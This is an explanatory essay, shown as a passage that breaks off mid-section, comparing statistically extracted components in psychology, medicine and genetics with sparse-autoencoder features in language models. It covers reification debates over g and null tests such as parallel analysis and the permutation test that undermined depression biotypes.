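# Are statistically discovered factors real? Tests from psychology, medicine and genetics for concepts found in neural networks

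## How hidden components are extracted from data

Researchers in many fields use statistics to extract hidden components from data. Psychologists have extracted general intelligence from test scores. Doctors have looked for subtypes of a disease in patients' measurements, geneticists for ancestral populations in DNA, and text analysts for topics in collections of documents. Analysts infer these components from patterns in observed measures rather than observing them directly. Statisticians call such a component a latent variable and the observed measures its indicators. More recently, researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks, have begun to extract components from the numbers that a language model computes while it processes text. They call these components features and have now extracted millions of them.

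People in all these fields have argued about whether the components exist or only summarise the data. Much of the argument depends on what the methods do with the data and what they assume.

### Spearman's general factor

The oldest of these methods is factor analysis, which began with the English psychologist Charles Spearman. *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (Spearman, 1904) compared six measures of boys at a preparatory school: their examination results in four subjects, a ranking of their musical talent, and a laboratory test of how small a difference in pitch they could hear. Every pair of measures correlated positively. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in a perfect linear relation, and 0 that they have no linear relation.) Classics and French correlated at 0.83, and the weakest pair, pitch and music, correlated at 0.40. A measure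 that correlated strongly with one of the others tended to correlate strongly with all of them, and classics had the strongest correlations overall.

Spearman's explanation was that one common function enters into all six measures to different degrees, and that the rest of each measure is specific to it. After correcting for measurement error, he estimated the ratio of common to specific parts as 99 to 1 for classics, 74 to 26 for mathematics and 49 to 51 for music. Psychologists now call the common part g.

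Statisticians write the model like this:

x = Λf + e

Here x is the list of one person's test scores, f is that person's standing on the factor (or factors), and e is the part of each score that the factor doesn't explain. The matrix Λ holds the loadings, which are the weights that connect the factor to each test. Analysts usually standardize the scores and the factor to mean 0 and variance 1. The key assumption is that the unexplained parts of different tests are uncorrelated with each other and with the factor. Any correlation between two tests must then come from the factor, and with a single factor it equals the product of their loadings.

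Suppose four tests have these loadings on one factor: vocabulary 0.8, arithmetic 0.7, puzzles 0.6 and memory 0.5. Vocabulary and arithmetic must then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Vocabulary must correlate at 0.48 with puzzles and 0.40 with memory, arithmetic at 0.42 with puzzles and 0.35 with memory, and puzzles at 0.30 with memory. The factor accounts for 64% of the variance in vocabulary scores (0.8 squared) but only 25% in memory scores.

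An analyst knows the six correlations but not the loadings. If the model holds, the analyst can calculate the loadings from the correlations. For example, the squared loading of vocabulary is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. Real correlations are noisy, so software searches for the loadings whose products come closest to them.

Because there are six correlations and only four loadings, the model can fail to fit the data. The four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. Multiplying the two correlations in each split gives 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42, which all equal 0.168 because each is the product of all four loadings. The differences between these products, which Spearman called tetrad differences, are therefore zero, and in the 1920s he made this the test of whether one factor is enough. Now suppose the memory test used digits, so that being at ease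 with numbers helped on both memory and arithmetic and raised their correlation from 0.35 to 0.50. One product would rise to 0.24 while the other two stayed at 0.168, and a single factor would no longer fit.

In Spearman's figures for classics, French, English and mathematics, the three products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. These are nearly equal, and because each correlation came from at most 33 boys, the differences could easily be due to chance. But when Spearman compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, what the Latin pair had in common correlated at only 0.86 with what the French pair had in common, so each language seemed to involve something specific to it beyond the common function. Later psychologists needed several factors for most batteries of tests. Λ then has one column per factor, and the analyst has to decide how many factors to use and how to choose among sets of loadings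 that fit equally well.

### Clusters and topics

Cases can have a factor to different degrees, whereas k-means clustering puts each case in exactly one group. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the program places k centres among the data, often at random. It assigns every case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned cases, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. For example, suppose six patients have readings of 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12, and the two starting centres are at 1 and 2. The first pass leaves the patient at 1 alone and groups the other five, so the centres move to 1 and 7.6. The patients at 2 and 3 then join the first cluster, and the centres settle at 2 and 11. If the analyst had asked for three clusters, the program would have returned three from the same readings. The procedure reduces the total squared distance between cases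 and their centres, but it can stop before reaching the lowest possible total.

Topic models let a case belong to several components at once. In latent Dirichlet allocation, the standard topic model, a topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and a document is a mixture of topics. The model treats each word in a document as if it had been chosen by drawing a topic from the document's mixture and then drawing a word from that topic. If a document is 70% finance and 30% rivers, and "bank" has probability 0.04 in the finance topic and 0.01 in the rivers topic, then each word of the document has a probability of 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.031 of being "bank". Fitting the model means finding topics and mixtures that would make the observed word counts likely. The "Dirichlet" in the name is a probability distribution over mixtures, and its settings control whether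 documents tend to have a few topics or many. The program returns the topics as unnamed lists of words, and a person labels them, for example by writing "sport" beside a list that begins "match, league, goal". Geneticists fit nearly the same model to DNA, with ancestral populations in place of topics.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, its activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to rebuild those activations from a few items in a large learned dictionary. With x for the activation, it has an encoder and a decoder:

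Encoder: z = ReLU(Ex + b)

Decoder: x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix E, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative numbers with zero (that replacement is the function ReLU). The resulting list z has one entry per dictionary item and gives the strength with which each is active. The decoder adds up the corresponding columns of D, each weighted by its strength, to give the reconstruction x̂. A feature is one of these items: a direction in the space of activations, together with its strength on each input. Training adjusts all four sets of numbers, E, b, D and c, to make the following loss small on average:

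Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises activity, with a weight α set by the analyst. Without some such rule the strengths would be arbitrary, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions allows infinitely many ways to write the same activation. For example, three arrows of equal length in a plane, 120° apart, add up to zero, so an activation equal to one arrow also equals twice that arrow plus the other two. The penalty is α for the single arrow and 4α for the longer combination, so training favours the single arrow.

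As a side effect, the penalty shrinks the strengths of features that ought to be active. Several newer designs get their sparsity in other ways. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes designs that learn a threshold below which a feature counts as off, and others that keep a fixed number of features for each input. All these objectives measure reconstruction and sparsity. As Lamsiyah and colleagues stress, they don't measure whether the dictionary matches a structure that was already in the network. Researchers who generate artificial data can check this by comparing the learned dictionary with the one they used to make the data, but no such reference dictionary exists for a language model.

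In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google with 26 layers, using 500 million tokens of web text. Each activation has 2,304 numbers, and the dictionary had 32 times as many features, 73,728. In different runs they allowed between 80 and 320 features to be active at a time. Training one such SAE took about twelve hours on a single graphics processor.

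### Why researchers expect more features than neurons

Factor analysis and its relatives return at most as many directions as the data has dimensions, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. For a layer with 2,304 numbers, the limit would be 2,304 directions. A dictionary 32 times wider than the layer goes far beyond that limit. There are two reasons to look for more directions. The number of potential concepts "vastly exceeds the available neurons", as *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) puts it, and many single neurons respond to several unrelated things.

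Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network could store one feature along each of these, an arrangement called superposition. An active feature then also registers faintly along other features' directions. If features are rarely active, they seldom interfere with each other, and a function like ReLU can filter out the faint signals.

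Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, in which two features share a single number h. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and h is the first minus the second, so h is 1 when only the first is on and -1 when only the second is on. The code fails only when both are on, because h is then 0, the same as when both are off. If each feature is on independently 5% of the time, this happens on 0.25% of inputs, and the ReLU readout recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout recovers half of the variance, however rare the features are.

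Elhage and colleagues also showed that a network can learn such codes in training. They trained a small network to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

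These are toy models on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. The evidence from trained language models is less direct. In a 2023 experiment discussed by Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues found early-layer neurons that respond both to a particular compound word and to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activations of three such neurons identified it almost perfectly. This is consistent with superposition, but the experiment did not count more features than neurons. The choice of dictionary width therefore rests on an unconfirmed hypothesis. That choice was productive in one respect, because Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, could interpret a large number of the features they extracted by applying an SAE to a one-layer language model. According to Anthropic's summary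 of the work, they split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A wider dictionary supplies more candidate features, but Shi and colleagues state explicitly that the extra width does not establish that these are the network's own features.

An SAE also assumes that each feature is a straight line with a strength along it. Some representations may not have that shape, but an SAE will still return a reconstruction of them. Shi and colleagues cite work in which the days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles in two-dimensional planes, although they add that several correlated straight-line features could also produce a circle.

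Every method in the table below likewise returns components only after the analyst has made some decisions about them.

| Method | What the analyst observes | What the method extracts | What the analyst chooses beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis | Scores of many people on several tests | Loadings, and an estimate of each person's standing on each factor | The tests, the number of factors, a rule for choosing among equally good loadings |
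| k-means | Measurements of many cases | k centres and one label per case | k, the scale of each measurement, the starting centres |
| Topic model | Word counts in many documents | Word probabilities for each topic, and each document's mixture | The number of topics, the vocabulary, the Dirichlet settings |
| Sparse autoencoder | One layer's activations on many tokens | A dictionary of directions, and each feature's strength on each token | The layer, the text, the size of the dictionary, the degree of sparsity |

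### Differences between people and changes within one network

Factor analysis and SAEs both rebuild a list of numbers as a weighted sum of directions, but they usually describe different kinds of variation. Spearman's cases were boys, and a factor from such data describes how people differ from one another. If all the boys had been equally able, the data would have contained no general factor, however much ability each boy used in the examination. An SAE's cases are tokens that all pass through one network with fixed weights, so a feature describes how that network's state changes from one input to the next.

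Differences between people and changes within one person can run in opposite directions. Across typists, speed and accuracy tend to go together because practised typists are better at both, but a single typist who speeds up makes more mistakes. A factor that distinguishes people is therefore not, on its own, evidence for a corresponding part inside any one of them. SAEs avoid this problem because their data come from inside the network, but activations can still vary along a direction that the network's later layers never use. Which kind of variation each field studies is also more a matter of habit than necessity. A psychologist can test one person every day for months, and a researcher can run a factor analysis on the benchmark scores of a hundred language models.

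### Reification

Spearman found that ratings of intelligence and tests of the senses at a village school correlated at only 0.38 on average, but at almost exactly 1 after he corrected for measurement error. He concluded that "there really exists a something" that one may provisionally call general intelligence, and he left the question of what it was out of his paper.

Spearman had tested his formula on a case with a known answer. A man and a woman shot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their scattered hits correlated at 0.52, and from these the formula correctly gave a correlation of 1.00 between the bands they had aimed at. This is good evidence that the formula can find a shared target where there is one, but it cannot show that a single shared target exists whenever the formula gives 1. By the 1930s Spearman was more guarded. He defined g as a quantity produced by statistical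 operations and left the question of what lay behind it to research.

He was now avoiding reification, which means treating a statistical summary as a thing that exists and acts, without evidence beyond the summary. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould later argued that g had been reified in this way. A teacher reifies g by saying that a pupil does well in every subject because of her high g, when the only evidence of her high g is that she does well in every subject. An engineer could do the same with a language model by attributing a false answer to an active "deception feature", when all anyone knows about the feature is that it is active on passages about lying. Both explanations might be true, but what evidence would justify them, beyond the fact that the method returned the component?

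## What it means to call a component real

People who argue about whether g is real often mean different things by "real". Some may mean only that test scores correlate positively, and others that a single property of the brain makes them correlate. Almost nobody disputes the correlations, but they don't settle whether such a property exists. Psychologists have proposed several positions between these two, and researchers who study neural networks now disagree in similar ways.

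### Realism about g

A realist about g holds that people differ in some general property before anyone tests them, and that this property helps to produce their scores. In the 1920s Spearman suggested that it might be a mental energy that all of a person's abilities draw on. Arthur Jensen, an educational psychologist at Berkeley and the best-known realist of later decades, argued that g has a biological basis, and that the tests with the highest g loadings are also the most closely related to physical measures such as brain size. If he was right about the tests, it's hard to explain g as a product of the arithmetic alone.

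Such evidence has other possible explanations. Several separate abilities could each be related to brain size, and a composite of them would then be related to it as well. Guttman (1992), commenting on Jensen's work, pointed out that the biological hypothesis makes little sense unless the scores have a single common factor. Abilities that help each other develop could also produce positive correlations without any common cause.

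### Gould's charge and Carroll's reply

Gould attacked this realism in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), a history of attempts to rank people by intelligence. He accepted the mathematics of factor analysis but rejected the step from an axis in a mathematical space to a "thing" that has a place in the brain, has a definite heritability, and can be measured by a single number.

Part of Gould's argument was that a strong general factor doesn't prove a common cause. His age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, his pet turtle's weight and the average distance between galaxies had all increased together. A factor analysis of yearly figures for all five would return a strong general factor, but nobody would conclude that one thing was driving them. Gould also argued that even if g has a cause, factor analysis can't identify it. Some people might do well on most tests because they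 were born smarter, or because they had good schools, enough food and books at home.

Gould's more technical argument was that g depends on how the analyst places the axes. Suppose two verbal tests each load 0.7 on a general factor and 0.4 on a second factor, while two mathematical tests load 0.7 and −0.4. Tests of the same kind then correlate at 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65, and tests of different kinds at 0.7² − 0.4² = 0.33. If the analyst rotates both axes by 45 degrees, the verbal tests load 0.78 on one new factor and 0.21 on the other, the mathematical tests load 0.21 and 0.78, and the correlations are unchanged. The general factor has disappeared, and there is now a verbal factor and a mathematical factor. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone preferred solutions of this kind in the 1930s. Gould asked how g could be an entity if it came from only one of many possible ways to position the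 axes.

In *The Debunking of Scientific Fossils and Straw Persons*, Jensen (1982) called Gould's book an example of the ideological bias that Gould claimed to find in others. He also argued that every science proposes unobserved quantities to explain observations, and that Gould had mistaken this practice for reification.

Carroll (1995) defended factor analysis in more detail in *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)*. Carroll, a psychologist who spent much of his career studying the structure of mental abilities, agreed that factors are not physical things. He described them as sources of variance or latent traits, useful in the way mass and force are in physics. He considered any claim that a factor causes something to be a hypothesis for later research to confirm or reject.

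Carroll also argued that some positions of the axes are better than others. Analysts usually look for what Thurstone called simple structure, in which each test loads on few factors and its other loadings are close to zero. In the example, they could give each pair of tests its own factor, on which those two tests load at 0.81 and the other two load at zero. The two factors must then correlate at about 0.51, and a higher-order general factor is one way to explain that correlation. Thurstone had accepted such a factor by 1941. Gould thought it rarely accounted for more than a small percentage of the information in a set of tests. Carroll estimated that it typically makes up about half of the variance a cognitive test shares with others.

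Gould was right that factor analysis alone can't show that g is a real thing, and Carroll didn't claim that it could. But the argument from rotation doesn't show that g is unreal. The same argument would count equally against Thurstone's verbal and mathematical abilities, and evidence from outside the correlations might favour g over those abilities or the reverse. Gould's two explanations of high scores, birth and upbringing, are also both compatible with the scores having common causes, but differ on what those causes are.

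Carroll's reply has weaknesses too. Simple structure is an assumption about how abilities are arranged, and the higher-order factor is largely another way of describing the correlations among the other factors, as Gould had said. Carroll conceded that a g extracted mainly from verbal tests will lean towards verbal ability, and that psychologists still disagreed over whether g is one trait or a composite of several. He wrote that when analysts find a general factor, there is reason to believe that it "exists in the data", which is a much weaker claim than the one Gould attacked. Carroll (1994) had similarly preferred to say that psychologists can postulate and estimate parameters that belong to individuals and account for their varied intellectual behaviour. This leaves open whether such a parameter corresponds to one thing in a person.

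### Summaries and hypothetical entities

MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) gave separate definitions to "intervening variable" and "hypothetical entity," terms that psychologists such as Clark Hull had used as though they meant roughly the same thing.

An intervening variable, in their sense, is shorthand for a relation among observations. Electrical resistance is an example if it is defined as voltage divided by current, since anyone who has measured the voltage and current correctly can't be wrong about the resistance. A hypothetical construct refers to something that nobody has observed directly, such as an electron. Its meaning includes more than the observations that led to it, and they called this extra part surplus meaning. A physicist could be right about every voltage and current and still be wrong about electrons.

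Psychologists can use g in either sense. If g is only a weighted sum of a pupil's test scores, it exists as soon as someone calculates it, but it can't explain the scores that went into it. If g is an unobserved property of the pupil, it could explain her scores, but that property may not exist. Someone who claims that the property exists, but has evidence only for the weighted sum, is reifying g.

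In practice, a summary is hard to keep free of surplus meaning, because anyone who describes what a group of tests has in common is already guessing how other tests with the same property will behave. Meehl made this point himself seven years later, in a paper with Lee Cronbach.

### Nomological networks

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how a psychologist can defend the claim that a test measures an attribute when no observation defines that attribute. The psychologist sets out the laws in which the attribute occurs. Some of these laws connect it with other unobserved attributes, and some connect it with things people can observe. Cronbach and Meehl called this system of laws a nomological network. An attribute is scientifically admissible only if at least some laws in its network involve observations, and researchers learn more about it by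 adding laws and making them more precise.

Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told that they have failed a psychology exam. A psychologist can use the test to predict sweating without a theory of what it measures, but calling it a test of proneness to anxiety requires ruling out alternatives, such as that it measures academic ambition. In their example, the test also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.55 with how much less efficiently people think under painful electric shocks, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. We would expect this pattern from a test of anxiety, but not from a test of ambition.

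They treated factors in the same way. A psychologist may use factors simply as a convenient frame of reference, but one who regards them as "real dimensions" takes on a heavy burden of proof. In one of their examples, an investigator extracts a large factor from tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities, and interprets it as skill with words. Then a test in which people arrange blocks by following mimed instructions also loads heavily on the factor. The investigator has to change the interpretation, although the original correlations have not changed.

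One weakness of this approach is that few psychological theories are precise enough to support such a network. If a predicted correlation fails to appear, either of the two tests or the theory may be at fault, and the result alone doesn't show which. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* argues that few researchers have even tried to follow the advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. Successful predictions support the attribute in the theory, but they can't distinguish it from another attribute that always accompanies it, because both would lead to the same predictions.

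### Validity as causation

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden, psychologists in Amsterdam, argued in 2003 that the standard latent variable models only make sense if the latent variable exists independently of the data. In 2004 they defined a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury rise and fall. A test of g meets neither if there is no g, however well its scores predict success at school. Under this definition, correlations can be evidence that a test is valid, but they don't make it valid.

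This definition makes clear what a realist claims, although for data on differences between people it requires only a cause of those differences, not a part at work inside each person. It is also hard to apply, because a psychologist has to say how an attribute produces answers to test questions, and for most attributes nobody can. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that this is even harder for language models, because it isn't clear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute rather than just behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Interpretability research might eventually supply the missing mechanism, but Freiesleben considers existing results too narrow, because they mostly concern things like a single landmark or the addition of numbers. He therefore prefers Cronbach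 and Meehl's networks, which researchers can build without first deciding whether the attribute exists.

His objection is weaker against SAE features than against a broad ability like reasoning. Features are often narrow, and researchers can look for them in the activations and change them, so Borsboom's two conditions are at least testable.

### Directions and catalogues

The word "feature" has two meanings, which makes it harder to say what a realist about features believes. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), researchers use it both for a part of a network, such as a direction in activation space, and for what that part represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. An SAE returns directions, which are candidate vehicles. Any list of numbers other than all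 zeros defines a direction, so directions exist in a trivial sense, and nobody doubts that the bridge exists. The disputed claim is that the network uses a particular direction to represent the bridge.

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, separates a weak version of this claim from a strong one. The weak version is that networks represent some concepts as directions, and Smith thinks there is now considerable evidence for it. The strong version is that networks represent everything this way and that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. If that were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole computation. Smith thinks the strong version is probably false, and that finding many more concepts represented as directions would do little to support it.

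One of his reasons is that a larger catalogue of features can hide how a network works. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. An SAE with room for nine features could learn "red circle", "red square" and the other seven combinations. It might rebuild the activations well, but a reader of the catalogue would miss that the network combines colours with shapes. In the extreme case, an SAE could learn one feature for every item in its data.

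Some parts of a computation may also have no meaning that a person could find in the text. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a count of the repetitions, and the count needn't correspond to anything in the input. Other information may not be stored as a separate item. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a long search through possible continuations favored that move. The choice depends on the whole search, and the reason for it may not be stored in any single place in the system.

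These possibilities matter for one proposed approach to safety, in which researchers would list all of a model's features and check whether any are dangerous. This approach needs the strong claim, because otherwise a dangerous goal might never appear on the list. Finding one worrying representation requires only the weak claim. Even a complete list of concepts would leave out how the model combines them. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, which could mean that it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If the system represents that something harmful will happen, this could be a prediction or a goal.

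### The charge of automated reification

In *Reify This* (2026), published in The Ideas Letter, Leif Weatherby, Tyler Shoemaker and Benjamin Recht brought Gould's charge of reification against this research. They describe an SAE as a "modern, computationally intensive form of factor analysis" and object to two steps in how Anthropic's researchers applied one to its model Claude. The researchers treated recurring patterns in Claude's internal numbers, called features, as the model's concepts. They then gave Claude texts on which each feature was active and had it write the labels. The psychologists who believed in g had to interpret their factors themselves. Weatherby and his co-authors call the new procedure "automated reification".

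They support this with labels from later SAE experiments by other researchers. In one, the label for the word "In" described a space followed by a capital T or D. In another, the label for the sentence "Homer takes us on an epic journey" was "numeric values and related words".

The comparison with factor analysis is partly fair, since neither method names its components. The bad labels show that naming can fail, but the essay doesn't measure how often. A wrong label also counts against the name more than against the component. Cronbach and Meehl's investigator was wrong to interpret the factor as skill with words, but the pattern of correlations still existed.

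*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), the Anthropic paper under attack, was more cautious than the essay suggests. Templeton and colleagues claimed that many features correspond to recognisable concepts, and that amplifying some of them changes the model's answers in ways that fit those concepts. They did not claim to have a complete list, and speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features than the 34 million in their largest dictionary. They wanted interpretability, and described reconstruction and sparsity as substitutes for it. They also warned against reading too much into the existence of features related to deception, because a model can represent lying without lying.

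The researchers' best answer to the charge of reification is that they changed features and observed what the model did. Spearman could not increase a boy's g and test him again. But this evidence also has limits. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, calls steering a "somewhat artificial exercise" because researchers usually have to push a feature beyond the strength it would normally reach. The speculation about undiscovered features is also questionable. Researchers expected them partly because the model could recall facts for which nobody had found a feature. As Smith points out, that inference holds only if the model needs a separate direction for each fact it knows, which is part of the strong claim.

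The realism that critics attack does appear in the field's own literature. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes the search for "the true, disentangled features", and Williams and colleagues quote this phrase as an example of an assumption that the field should examine. They doubt that a network has only one correct decomposition. Biologists explain an animal through its organs, cells and molecules without having to decide which is the real level. Similarly, if a wider dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones, neither dictionary has to be wrong. Williams and colleagues would judge each by how well it helps researchers understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

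Allowing several decompositions is a good reply to the demand for one true list of components, but it makes mistakes harder to define. A feature might help a researcher predict what a network will do even though the network never uses it. Anyone who allows several good decompositions still has to say what each component is useful for and what the evidence shows about it.

### A ladder of claims

Most of these positions differ in how much they claim, so the table orders the claims from least to most demanding. The claims apply to any component, and the example is a hypothetical feature labeled "lying".

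| Claim about a component | What the analyst has to show | Example: a feature labelled "lying" |
|---|---|---|
| It summarises the data | It captures a pattern in the data that produced it | It is active on passages about lying and improves the reconstruction of their activations |
| It recurs | A repeated analysis returns it, with another seed, sample or model | New SAEs contain a feature that is active on the same passages |
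| It predicts something new | It predicts results that played no part in extracting or naming it | Its strength predicts which answers will be false in new conversations, better than a simpler measure does |
| It has effects when changed | Changing it alters behaviour more than a comparable change elsewhere does | Removing it makes false answers rarer, and removing similar features doesn't |
| It is a unit the system itself uses | The system relies on it during normal operation | The network computes it at ordinary strengths, and later layers use it in producing false answers |

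Calling a component an intervening variable claims only that it summarises the data. Cronbach and Meehl asked for successful predictions, and Borsboom and his colleagues asked that the component cause the measurements. The strong feature hypothesis requires showing that the network itself uses the features and that the catalogue of features is complete. Williams and colleagues would allow several different sets of units to pass the completeness test.

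The last two claims are easy to confuse. Heating a computer chip can change its output, but temperature isn't a variable in the program the chip is running. Similarly, adding a large amount of some direction to a network's activations may change its answers even if the network doesn't normally use that direction.

Evidence for one claim in the table doesn't necessarily establish the claims above it. A feature could have a reliable effect in one network even if an SAE trained with another seed doesn't return it, and a component could recur in every sample because the same flaw in the method produces it each time. The top claim can also be false, because some methods return components from data that contain no such pattern to summarise.

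## Testing whether data without the structure would give the same result

A k-means program returns as many clusters as the analyst requests, even when the data form a single cloud. Factor analysis returns factors from random numbers, and an SAE returns features from almost any activations. Before treating a component as a summary of real structure, a researcher therefore needs a null test, which means running the whole method on data or models that lack the claimed structure. If the results are about as good as the original ones, the original results are not evidence for the structure.

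### Parallel analysis

In 1965 the psychologist John Horn proposed parallel analysis, a null test that uses eigenvalues to decide how many factors to keep. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it accounts for, measured in units of one standardized test's variance, so with 20 tests, the eigenvalues add up to 20. Many psychologists kept every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because they reasoned that a factor should account for more variance than a single test does.

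This rule can mislead because unrelated tests also produce eigenvalues above 1. Two tests that correlate at r have eigenvalues of 1 + r and 1 − r, so a chance correlation of 0.1 gives an eigenvalue of 1.1. With 20 unrelated tests and 100 people, the largest eigenvalue averages about 1.9, and close to half of the 20 eigenvalues are above 1.

Horn proposed generating random data with the same number of people and tests, calculating the eigenvalues, repeating this many times and averaging the results. The analyst keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the average random eigenvalue of the same rank. Suppose the four largest eigenvalues in the real data are 6.0, 2.4, 1.5 and 1.2, and the random averages are 1.9, 1.7, 1.6 and 1.5. The analyst keeps two factors, where the older rule would have kept at least four. Many analysts now use the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues instead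 of the average, and some shuffle each column of real scores instead of generating new numbers.

Parallel analysis tests only whether chance could have produced the factors. Gould's five series, which included his age and the price of Swiss cheese, would pass if he had enough years of data, because their correlations are not accidents of sampling and shuffling the years would destroy them. A null test excludes only the explanation built into the null data, so the analyst has to choose that explanation carefully.

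### Four biotypes of depression

The choice of null data became important in a dispute over the biology of depression. A doctor diagnoses depression when a patient reports at least five of nine symptoms, so two patients with the same diagnosis can have very different symptoms. In *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016) looked for subtypes in brain scans instead of symptoms, and called them biotypes.

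The researchers scanned people at rest and measured activity in 258 regions of each brain. For every pair of regions, they calculated how closely the two signals rose and fell together, called functional connectivity. This gave more than 33,000 measures per person. To find the subtypes, they used data from 220 patients at two sites, all with active, treatment-resistant depression.

The analysis had three main steps:

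1. They kept the connectivity measures that correlated most strongly with the patients' symptoms, which they had scored on the 17 items of a standard depression scale. The number kept was about 80% of the number of patients, or roughly 176.
2. They applied canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of the connectivity measures and a weighted sum of the symptoms that correlate with each other as highly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The first pair mainly involved loss of pleasure and slowed movement, and the second involved anxiety and insomnia. The squared correlations were 0.91 and 0.95.
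3. They placed each patient on a plane using the two connectivity sums and applied hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar patients or groups. They chose four clusters, partly because that number gave the highest ratio of variance between clusters to variance within them. The clusters contained between 20% and 34% of the patients.

Drysdale and colleagues then used classifiers to distinguish patients of each of the four types from healthy people, with a sensitivity and specificity of 82–93%, including in new data. In 154 patients, the types also predicted who would respond to transcranial magnetic stimulation, a treatment that applies magnetic pulses to part of the brain. If this held up, doctors could use a scan to decide whom to treat this way.

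None of these results directly tests whether there are four types. A classifier can separate depressed patients from healthy people even if the patients vary continuously among themselves. Treatment response can also be predictable in that case, because patients at opposite ends of the range can respond differently.

### Rerunning the selection on shuffled data

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, applied nearly the same procedure to 187 Dutch patients with depression, anxiety or both. From 37,675 connectivity measures they selected the 150 most strongly correlated with any of 17 symptoms. The first two canonical correlations were 0.99 and 0.97, and the standard formula gave p < 0.0001. (A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if the null hypothesis is true.)

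A rough calculation shows why such numbers are less impressive than they look. With 37,675 measures and 17 symptoms, there are about 640,000 correlations to choose from. If connectivity and symptoms were unrelated, a typical correlation in 187 patients would be within about 0.07 of zero, but the 150 largest would be around 0.27 or more, and each would have a p-value below 0.001 if tested alone.

The next step, canonical correlation analysis, adds to the problem. A regression that predicts one symptom from 150 random variables in 187 patients will account for 150/186, or 81%, of that symptom's variance on average. Canonical correlation analysis can fit even more closely, because it also chooses the combination of symptoms to predict. Dinga and colleagues point out that introductory texts recommend 10 to 42 people per variable for this method, while the biotype procedure had about 1.3.

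Dinga and colleagues used a permutation test to find out what the procedure would return by chance. They shuffled the symptom records so that each patient's brain scan was paired with another patient's symptoms. This kept the correlations among the symptoms and those among the brain measures, but broke any link between the two. They then used the shuffled symptoms to select 150 brain measures again and reran the canonical correlation analysis. They did all of this, including the shuffling, 1,999 times.

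Correlations as high as the real ones were common in the shuffled data. The p-values were 0.64 for the first canonical correlation and 0.99 for the second.

The selection had to be repeated after each shuffle. If the 150 measures had been chosen once, from the real data, before the symptoms were shuffled, only the real analysis would have used measures picked to match its symptoms. The real correlations could then have looked unusual even if the brain measures had nothing to do with depression. Every other choice an analyst makes by looking at the outcome, including which outliers to remove and which of several methods to report, also has to be repeated after each shuffle.

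Dinga and colleagues also checked the correlations in patients left out of the fitting. They divided the sample into ten parts, selected measures and fitted weights on nine, and applied those weights to the tenth. The correlations averaged 0.07 and −0.07 across the ten parts, so almost all of the original 0.99 and 0.97 had come from fitting noise.

### Testing the clusters against a single cloud

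Even a significant correlation between connectivity and symptoms would not have shown that patients form separate groups, so Dinga and colleagues ran another null test for the clusters. They measured the spread of the patients' two connectivity sums and the correlation between them. Then they drew 187 artificial patients from a single two-dimensional bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with the same spread and correlation, clustered them in the same way, and repeated this many times.

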